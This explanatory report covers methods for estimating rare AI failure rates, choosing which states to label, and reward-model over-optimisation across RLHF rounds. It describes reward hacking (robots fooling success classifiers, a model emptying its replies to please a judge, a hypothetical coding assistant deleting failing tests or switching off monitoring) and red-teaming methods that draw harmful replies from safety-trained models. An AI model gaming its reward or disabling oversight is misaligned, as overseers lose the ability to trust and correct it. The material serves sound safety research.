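| f, chance of failure | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| p × √f | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |
| Labels out of 1,000 | 497 | 503 |
| Weight of one failure, p/q | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The true failure rate is about 101 per million sessions. With 1,000 random labels, the team has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. With the square-root rule, it can expect to see about five failures, all in database sessions. Five failures would give an estimate of 5 × 0.0199 / 1,000, or about 100 per million. Random sampling would need around 26,000 labels to be as precise.

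Putting half the labels on sessions that almost never fail guards against a rare but very large error in the estimate. If the team instead sampled in proportion to p × f, 990 labels would go to database sessions and 10 to routine ones. The estimate would usually be close, but if one of the ten routine sessions failed, that failure would have a weight of about 100 and would push the estimate above 100,000 per million. The average squared error would be exactly as large as under random sampling.

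In practice the team can draw sessions at random and keep each one with probability √f(x), which here means one database session in ten and one routine session in a thousand. It would have to screen about 500,000 sessions to collect 1,000 for labelling, so it needs a program to do this. Nobody knows f exactly, so the team uses the failure predictor's estimate instead. Errors in the estimate make the result noisier but don't bias it, as long as the estimate is never zero for a dangerous state.

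Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For driving, the guided method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000, 34 times as many. These gains are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because estimating the rate requires covering all the important ways of failing.

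Poor coverage is hard to notice because if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous state as nearly safe, most samples will leave it out, and the estimate will usually be too low without looking unreliable. The team can limit this risk by continuing to label some ordinary states. Li and colleagues give a method for bounding the probability of unseen kinds of failure, and they extend it to skewed samples if the weights p/q are known and do not exceed a fixed maximum B. Drawing a share 1/B of the sample from ordinary use guarantees that maximum. For example, if one label in ten goes to ordinary sessions, no failure can have a weight above ten.

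Reweighting can't give a failure rate for attacks. If a tester forges a message that no user has ever received, nobody knows its p(x), and an estimate based on past sessions would be zero. How often such messages arrive will depend on attackers, who may send more once they learn that the messages work.

### Failure search in language models

Because a language model's replies to the same request vary, a failure can be rare even within a single state. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its replies were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

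To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful replies. They sampled replies from the unsafe version, then reweighted them to estimate the original model's probabilities. These weights are easy to calculate because both versions assign an exact probability to every reply. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The unsafe version serves the same purpose as Uesato and colleagues' early agents, but the researchers can make one whenever they need it if they have access to the model's parameters.

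Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised Llama's chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. Even a very accurate estimate for one state may therefore reveal little about another state that a person would see as almost identical.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain the model's weights to make a chosen event more common. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. The models were small, and the events in this test were just the appearance of particular words or word fragments in the output. On the smaller model,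 estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. Such estimates are rough, but they may be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

Yang and colleagues also explain that retraining tends to concentrate on the kinds of failure it finds first. This makes the others even harder to find, and the samples don't show that any are missing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of building a second one. The method repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished replies whose internal representations suggest that a failure is coming.

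While these methods look for rare replies to a given request, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, look for requests that produce a given reply. They trained an "investigator" model on ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, so that it learned to work backwards from a response to a prompt that would produce it. They then trained it further by rewarding prompts that made the desired response more likely. The investigator drew out harmful behaviour in every case on a subset of a standard test, and false statements in 85% of cases.

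At first, the investigator often used a single strategy, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. The researchers then trained new investigators with a penalty for prompts that earlier ones would have used, and these found other strategies. Without such a penalty, a team could spend 500 labels on variations of the same weakness.

Automatic judges did most of the labelling in the experiments on harmful replies and false statements. If a judge misses a type of harm, the search gets no reward for finding it.

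### Objections

The method that Uesato and colleagues used depends on weaker agents failing in the same places as stronger ones, and they say it is not enough when the failures look nothing alike. Some dangerous actions require skill. If an early version of the coding assistant couldn't work out how to use a stored password, a predictor trained on its records would rate sessions with stored passwords as safe. A later version that could use the passwords might fail in those sessions while reviewers guided by the predictor were checking others.

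Research on coding agents gives the assumption some support. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only facts available before the agent starts work. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it did not, the predictor ranks them correctly about 84% of the time, so much of the risk of failure is visible in the starting state. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that scores like this one mix the difficulty of a task with the ability of the model, and may contain nothing about how a particular run is going. That would be a serious flaw in an alarm meant to interrupt bad runs, but a team choosing where to start its tests mainly needs to know which tasks are difficult. However, this evidence concerns only failure to solve a task, and an assistant may solve a task while doing something unsafe,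 such as using someone else's password.

A second objection is that testers can always invent another attack, such as a new forged message, and 3,000 labels a year will cover very few of the possibilities. Some of the effort will go to states that no attacker or later policy would ever reach. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a sample of past queries to the worst behaviour that a much larger number of queries would bring out. Its authors hope that past queries will resemble future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest weighing the assumptions behind such forecasts against those behind a deliberate search. Forecasting suits accidents better than attacks, since an attacker has a strong reason to send queries unlike the old ones.

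Finding a failure does not fix it. A team might try to step in just before a predicted failure, but *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions by an accurate critic model could lower an agent's performance by up to 26 percentage points. The paper recommends testing such interventions in a small pilot first.

Uesato and colleagues cut their driving agent's failure rate roughly twentyfold by training it on tracks with sharper turns than it would normally meet. But one of their humanoid agents, which had learned to stay upright from every pose that had made it fall in training, still fell from others. If the team had tested it only on the old poses, they would have concluded that it was safe.

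## The case for labelling where the answer would change the policy

Even a label on a common or dangerous state is wasted as training data if the developers would train the same policy whatever the reviewer answered, although it may help to estimate a failure rate. Researchers in active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples that people label, therefore rank states by how much there is to learn from the answer. A selection rule scores every unlabelled state, people label the highest-scoring states, and the developers retrain the model and score the remaining states again.

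The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the states where the model is least sure what the label would be. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of p, the usual measure of its uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. It takes no account of whether the answer matters. Value of information does, by comparing how well the policy would do with and without the label:

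value of a label = (how often the state occurs) × (expected loss per visit without the label − expected loss per visit with it)

This version assumes that the label settles what to do in that state and reveals nothing about other states.

### Three states and one label

Suppose the team can afford one more label and has three states to choose from.

- **State A:** A user asks for a routine edit, and the tests pass. This happens in 900 of every 1,000 sessions, and the team already knows that the edit is safe.
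- **State B:** A user asks the assistant to tidy up old branches, and one of them contains work that nobody has merged into the main code. This happens in 50 of every 1,000 sessions. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that deleting such a branch is unsafe. An unsafe deletion costs 20 hours. Asking first costs one hour, because work stops until someone replies.
- **State C:** The company's monitoring is off, and the assistant is halfway through a change to the production database. It can finish or stop. The team has no idea which is right, and the wrong choice costs 100 hours. The assistant could get here only by switching off the monitoring itself, which no policy the team would consider does.

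In state B, deleting without a label loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours on average, so the assistant should ask, which takes one hour. With a label, it asks only when deletion is unsafe, which reduces the average loss to 0.2 hours per visit. The label saves 0.8 hours per visit, or 40 hours per 1,000 sessions. In state C, either choice loses 50 hours on average without a label and none with one, but there are zero visits, so the total saving is zero.

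| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits per 1,000 sessions | 900 | 50 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the label, in bits | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Hours saved per visit by a label | 0 | 0.8 | 50 |
| Hours saved per 1,000 sessions | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Choosing by frequency picks A, uncertainty sampling picks C, and value of information picks B. With a random sample of sessions, only one label in twenty would go to B.

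If an attacker can switch off the monitoring from outside, and does so in one session per 1,000, a label on C saves 50 hours and C moves ahead of B. The two labels are equally valuable when the attacker succeeds about once in 1,250 sessions. A team that cares only about its worst loss would put C first as soon as the attack became possible, however rare it was. Ranking by value of information can therefore put either an ordinary state or an attack first, depending on the team's estimate of how often the attack will happen, which may be little better than a guess.

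### Information about the model and information about its predictions

A model may be uncertain because it has seen too few labels or because reviewers themselves disagree. More labels help only with the lack of data. To tell the two apart, developers can train an ensemble, which is a set of models that all fit the existing labels but may differ elsewhere, and ask for labels where its members disagree. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) gives this idea an exact form, known as BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement):

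BALD(x) = H(average prediction for x) − average of the members' own H for x

Suppose two models both put the chance that an action is unsafe at 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each model's own prediction, so BALD, the difference between the two, is 0. If one model's estimate is 10% and the other's is 90%, the average is still 50%, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so BALD is 0.53. Uncertainty sampling ranks the two cases equally, but BALD ranks the second case higher, where a label would show which model is wrong.

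BALD measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that many parameters may have no bearing on the predictions anyone needs. They give an example in which labels far from the region of interest bring unlimited information about the parameters and, in the limit, none about the predictions in that region. Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

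EPIG(x) = average over x\* of [H(label of x\*) − expected H(label of x\*) once the label of x is known]

Here x\* is a state drawn at random from a target distribution, the mix of states on which the model has to do well. EPIG is high if labelling x would reduce the model's uncertainty about the states in that mix, including unlabelled ones.

In the three-state example, suppose reviewers never disagree and each label is informative only about its own state. BALD then equals the entropy, so it picks C. With ordinary sessions as the target, EPIG gives B 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036 bits and C nothing. If the attacker forces C once in 1,000 sessions, C gets only 0.001 bits, because EPIG doesn't include the 100-hour loss from a mistake there.

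| Rule | Choice in ordinary use | Choice if an attacker forces C once per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent state | A | A |
| Uncertainty sampling | C | C |
| BALD | C | C |
| EPIG | B | B |
| Value of information | B | C |

Uncertainty sampling and BALD make the right choice for the attack only by accident, since they would have picked C even without it. EPIG would switch to C only if the attack occurred in about 36 of every 1,000 sessions, or if the team gave such attacks a larger share of the target distribution.

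Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the rules on a simple classification problem with a budget of 50 labels. With a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting points at the extremes. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, since larger pools contain more unusual points, while EPIG performed well with the large pool. Another test was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using a pool that contained all ten digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice, and its lead over BALD was much larger than in tests where every digit was relevant. A company's logs probably resemble this mixed pool, since they contain abandoned sessions, duplicated requests and experiments that nobody will repeat.

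EPIG can also use states that people are not allowed to label. If customers' sessions are confidential, the team can include them in the target distribution and have reviewers label only the company's own sessions. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) presents the formula as a way to cope with distribution shift and traces it to a measure that MacKay proposed in 1992. The team still has to specify the new distribution it expects. With last month's sessions as the target, EPIG would favour much the same states as the case for visited states, and with forged messages it would favour attacks.

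### Labels that separate the best policies

Better predictions don't always lead to a better policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A rule that tries to learn every reward equally well would use four questions when two are enough.

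In general, a policy's expected total reward is

G(π) = Σₛ f_π(s) × r(s),

where f_π(s) is how often policy π is expected to visit state s and r(s) is the reward there. The difference between two policies is therefore

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σₛ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] × r(s).

A state that both policies visit equally often drops out of the sum, however uncertain its reward. The method of Lindner and colleagues, IDRL, uses this as follows:

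1. Draw several reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far, and train a policy for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty most.
4. Update the reward model and repeat.

The researchers tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. With IDRL, the swimming robot fell 2.4 points short of the best policy after 20 questions, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to reveal the most about the whole reward function. For a four-legged robot, the shortfalls were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. In the swimming task, IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function.

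IDRL's gains were less consistent across a set of standard robot-control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. It learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few tasks. It also took about 40 hours of computing in the corridor tasks, compared with two or three hours for the simpler rules. A program answered all the questions using the true reward function, so none of these results include human error.

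IDRL asks its questions while the policy is still learning. A safety team more often has a large archive of recorded sessions and has to decide which to label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this case. For a simplified class of problems they prove a limit of the form

policy's shortfall ≤ D + c × √(average of σ² over the states that the best policy visits).

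D depends only on the recorded data, σ is the reward model's uncertainty in a state, and c is a factor that sets how cautious the limit is. Labels can't change D, so their job is to reduce σ where the best policy goes. Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, the researchers' method, SURE, scores each state by

ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²).

The factor ρ is high for states from which the current policy tends to reach the states with the highest estimated value. SURE mixes in the ordinary distribution of the recorded data in case those estimates are wrong.

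The table shows the share of recorded states that needed a label for the trained policy to earn 95% of the reward it would have earned with every state labelled.

| Task | SURE | IDRL, adapted to recorded data | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 6.18% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

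Choosing by uncertainty alone was barely better than random choice in the mazes, where much of the uncertainty was about places off any useful route. SURE cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 10 to 19 compared with random choice. The number is still large for human reviewers. The medium maze had about 2 million recorded steps, so labelling 0.20% of them takes roughly 4,000 labels, more than the team of four produces in a year. Here too, the task supplied exact rewards as labels.

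These results support a warning by Kaufmann and colleagues that questions about regions the current policy may never visit can be wasted. Kaufmann and colleagues add that questions are also wasted when a batch contains many near-copies of the same one. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method draws questions from the current policy's behaviour, prioritises those on which the reward model is uncertain for lack of data, and groups similar questions to choose a varied set. With equal numbers of questions, it could outperform leading alternatives on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, even when the simulated teacher sometimes answered irrationally.

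### States where the policy exploits its reward model

Reward hacking is a reason to label states where the reward model is confident. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained robots using a classifier that estimated, from a camera image, the probability that the task was complete. The higher the probability, the higher the robot's reward. Robots trained this way tend to find images that the classifier wrongly scores as success, such as one showing an arm position absent from its training data.

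Singh and colleagues first tried uncertainty sampling, which did not work well. A classifier that is unsure about a state gives it a middling reward, so the robot has little reason to go there. The damage comes from false positives, failures that the classifier scores as successes, because the robot learns to seek them out in training. The researchers therefore had the robot pick the state with the highest predicted chance of success from those visited since its last question, then ask a person whether the task was really complete.

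They tried this on a real robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. People supplied 80 images of success for each task and answered between 25 and 75 questions. One version of the method also treated every state the robot visited as an example of failure unless a person had said otherwise. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Training method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
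|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions about the highest-scoring states | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Robot's own states as failures, no questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only ten trials per figure, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fixed classifier's complete failure is unlikely to be due to chance. The same rule would suit the coding assistant if its reward model had learned to favour changes that pass every test, because the highest-scoring sessions would then include some where the assistant had deleted the failing tests. Reviewers could catch these with a few dozen labels, while uncertainty sampling would miss them because the reward model would be confident in their scores. The rule is much less useful for finding good actions that the reward model wrongly scores as bad, since the policy learns to avoid them.

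### Tests on language models

For language models, a label is usually a comparison between two replies, so a selection rule has to choose which pair to show. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, later published as *Active Reward Modeling*, apply the statistical theory of experimental design to this choice. In their model, the information in a comparison depends on how much the two replies differ in the features the reward model uses, and on

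p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance that the first reply wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. As the researchers put it, a chess game between a world champion and a beginner says little about either player. Their preferred rule chooses a set of comparisons that are reasonably close and that differ from one another in many ways. They compared eight rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two rules from classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results.

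Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to label. They collected replies to each prompt from 30 language models and used different rules to pick two for an AI judge to compare. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and, separately, fine-tuned a policy on them by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model's benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

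| How the rule picks two replies | Fine-tuned policy | Reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's reply against a small model's, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large expected gap in quality between the replies produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairing a good reply with a bad one gives a clear training signal, without the noise that comes from comparing two similar replies.

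This result counts against the view that people should label wherever the answer is in doubt, because the judge's answer is usually predictable when the expected gap is large. The method with the best fine-tuning score used no judge and assumed that the large model's reply was better. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from choosing good training examples, and little from the labels. However, this method did worse than random choice for reward models and lost much of its advantage under two other training methods. Its assumption would also be a poor guide to safety, since a large model's reply can be better written but more dangerous.

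Rules that aim for variety have shown smaller gains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, had GPT grade a small set of a language model's own replies and used the grades to train a cheaper judge. They compared random replies with sets chosen so that every ungraded example was close to a graded one. With 1,700 grades, the varied sets raised the final model's score on a knowledge test by 1.26 to 1.38 points, against 1.00 for random choice. With 1,200 grades, random choice did better on a test of following instructions, gaining 1.42 points against 0.85 and 0.99 for the varied sets. Differences of this size are within the variation between training runs.

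The strongest evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, generating new replies from the current policy throughout training. For active selection, they first picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest estimated difference in reward. They compared this with picking pairs at random from the policy's own replies.

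Active choice brought little consistent benefit. In the tests on harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice produced policies that beat the starting model in 86%, 85% and 69% of comparisons for the three models, against 79%, 66% and 65% for active choice. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the two methods were close on two models, and random choice was ahead on the third. Oh and colleagues suggest that replies from the current policy are already relevant and varied enough for a random sample to teach the model most of what it needs.

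Active choice did help prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, random choice lowered its accuracy on general tests by an average of 9.6 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Active choice left its accuracy almost unchanged. With a weaker judge, the average loss was 12.4 points under random choice and 0.4 under active choice. In one example with the safety judge, Gemma-2B's replies grew shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, while its win rate according to that judge rose above 70%. This is reward hacking, and a person would have noticed it after labelling a few replies.

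The active rule took 181 seconds per training cycle on the researchers' hardware, 20.2 times as long as random choice, which took 9 seconds. That delay is large when an AI judge supplies labels almost instantly. It matters much less when a person spends five minutes on each label, because the rule adds only about three minutes of computing per cycle. The study by Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, with AI judges and models of at most 7 billion parameters. That rule doesn't estimate the value of information, so the results are stronger evidence against uncertainty-based choice than against labelling where the answer would change the policy.

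Differences between the candidate pools explain some of the conflict between the experiments. Active selection can help a lot when a few candidates are valuable and most are useless, as in the mazes or the digits, but even a perfect selection rule can help little when almost all candidates are about equally useful. Replies to everyday prompts may be about equally useful when the goal is average quality, but not when the goal is to find rare, severe failures such as damage to the production database, which random labels seldom reveal. Oh and colleagues measured average preference and general ability, so their results don't show how well either method would find such failures.

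### Noisy answers and confident mistakes

The states where a label would be most informative may also be the hardest to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues count ease of answering among the things a selection rule should consider. Suppose reviewers in state B judge deletion correctly only 75% of the time. If a reviewer calls it safe, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 20% to about 8%. Deleting would still lose about 1.5 hours on average, more than the one hour that asking takes, so the assistant should ask. It should also ask if the reviewer calls deletion unsafe. Since no single label can change the policy, the value of a label drops from 40 hours to zero.

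If two independent reviewers both called deletion safe, the chance that it is unsafe would fall below 3%, and deleting would be the better choice. Getting both opinions is worth about 11 hours per 1,000 sessions. If the team valued labels one at a time, it would never request the first. It can avoid this by valuing small groups of labels together, or by spending longer on each judgement.

Selection rules also depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose the team has been too confident about state A, and there is actually a 1% chance that the routine edit is unsafe, which would lose five hours each time. If asking first would again take an hour, a label on A would save only 0.04 hours per visit. But A occurs 900 times per 1,000 sessions, so the label would save 36 hours in total, almost as much as for B. A model that puts the chance at zero gives a label on A no value and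 never corrects its error. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used disagreement within an ensemble to choose comparisons, which has the same weakness when all the members make the same mistake. This method made performance worse on some tasks. The researchers call it a crude approximation to the reward model's uncertainty, and would ideally have chosen comparisons by their expected value of information.

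Even an accurate calculation applies only to the policies and environments it considers. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL seeks a good policy for one environment, and that its reward model may not work in others. Their food-collecting robot never queries the pear's reward because a wall and the four-step limit keep the pear out of reach. If someone later removed the wall, the robot could go to the pear with no feedback on whether the person wanted it.

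## Whether new policies leave the labelled states behind

A label does not become false when a policy changes. If deleting a customer's records without permission was unsafe in March, it is still unsafe in June. But by June the assistant may be doing things that nobody had labelled in March. Supporters of labelling visited states believe that this happens quickly and that regular new labels can keep up. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, where the problem develops in a loop:

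1. An early version of the coding assistant proposes changes to the company's code, and reviewers compare pairs of them.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Reviewers mostly preferred changes that came with tests, so the reward model gives higher scores to changes with more tests.
3. Developers train the assistant to earn high scores. It writes more tests, and at first its work improves. Later it writes hundreds of tests that check nothing, which no reviewer has ever seen.
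4. The score keeps rising, although reviewers would now prefer the older version's work.
5. Reviewers compare some of the new changes and reject the useless tests. Developers retrain the reward model, the trick stops paying, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call step 4 over-optimisation, meaning training beyond the point where a higher score brings better behaviour.

When a chatbot gives a single reply, the state is the user's request, which the policy can't influence, so only its replies can move away from the labelled ones. In a long conversation or an agent's task, the policy can also leave the labelled states. Most experiments on over-optimisation use single replies and therefore cover only the simpler case.

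### Old labels against fresh ones

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the start. Agents learned simulated robot tasks and Atari games from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. In both cases, a program that knew the true reward supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The agents with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally could go on forever.

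This was a hard test for old labels, because the early clips showed an untrained agent acting at random. A language model is already competent when people begin to label its replies, so the first labels should stay useful for longer. The researchers' normal schedule also favoured early labels, but it continued throughout training, with labels requested at a rate inversely proportional to the time already spent training, which gives the second hour as many labels as the third and fourth together.

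Because human judgements were too expensive for measuring over-optimisation precisely, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and kept 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the rest, optimised policies against those, and scored the policies with the gold model. As a policy was optimised further, its gold score rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

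They measured how far a policy π had moved from the original policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average, over replies from π, of ln[π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

At a KL of 6, the new policy's replies are typically about 400 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning closely followed

gain = d × (α − β ln d).

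Here α sets how much the policy gains at first and β how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. The best stopping point is where ln d = α/β − 1. Penalising distance in the training objective worked much like stopping early. It limited over-optimisation but did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance.

More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but training four times on the same labels did not. If the same threshold applied to the team of four, the team would need most of a year's labels to train one usable reward model from scratch. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer labels, though Gao and colleagues note that some of their other findings contradicted this.

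Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested fresh human labels. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers gave the crowdworkers new RLHF policies to talk to roughly once a week. They added the resulting comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

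Bai and colleagues then ran two versions of RLHF with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the earliest model's replies. The other took a third of its comparisons from that model, a third from replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Since both versions used the same number of labels, the gain must have come from which replies people labelled, or from better labelling. They think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

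All the weekly comparisons were about helpfulness, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety labels. To produce the project's safety labels, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of each pair, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few very good answers. Some early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the labelled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. The labels came from adversarially chosen states, but like a bare verdict of "unsafe", they didn't show the policy what to do instead.

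Fresh labels also get harder to produce. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches containing over a million comparisons of helpfulness and safety. As the models improved, annotators found a sharply rising share of reply pairs almost equally good. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the earliest model but only 67% of those from the weekly policies. A team that refreshes its labels may therefore need more of them, or more careful ones, in each round.

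### How quickly a reward model falls behind

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a reward model in regular use. It describes 15 successive versions of a model for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and Meta retrained its reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on four batches from late 2024. Guessing would score 50%.

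| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These comparisons used recorded conversations. When annotators held the conversations themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3% on the October batch, no better than guessing. In both cases, training on the new batch restored most or all of the lost accuracy.

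Changes in the policy don't explain the whole drop. If the September model had failed only because the chatbot kept moving away from it, its accuracy should have been worse in December than in October, but it was about the same. The batches may also have differed in other ways, such as the mix of users or slight changes in the questions for the annotators. To separate these causes, the company could have kept labelling some of the September chatbot's replies in every later batch.

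The old labels remained useful. The December reward model, trained on all the batches, did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. A team should therefore add new labels to its old ones rather than replace them.

Nie and colleagues also compared old and new states directly by training two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the first copy raised engagement among active users by 10.6% more than the second, and the average share of days on which people used it by 1.6% more. The reward model scored the replies in both cases, so the result supports training on current states but does not directly measure the value of human labels on those states.

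Version 12 of the chatbot over-optimised. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of users' conversations, when a win rate of 50% to 65% was normal. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was 43.7%. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in a week-long live test, and the replies contained far more emojis. The company decided to keep later versions below 65%, and engagement began to improve again. An unusually high win rate can therefore be an easily obtained warning of over-optimisation, especially if the rate is low on a second set of conversations.

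The loop worked well here, but users who got too many emojis for a week lost little, and the company could measure the problem automatically. Engagement is also a poor substitute for safety, since a chatbot may keep people talking by telling them what they want to hear.

### Whether more rounds keep helping

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

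gain = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

For example, let α be 0.3, β be 0.1 and the total distance be 15:

| Rounds | Distance covered in each | Total gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.52 |

A single round takes the policy well past its best stopping point, while each of two rounds ends close to it. Under the formula, every further doubling of the rounds would add another 1.04. That can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short steps. Keeping α and β constant also assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. If the old labels didn't help at all with new replies, four rounds would need four times as many labels as one.

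Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. Instead of people, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the policy passed a KL of about 200. By the fourth round the score no longer collapsed, although some over-optimisation remained. The gains levelled off after about three rounds.

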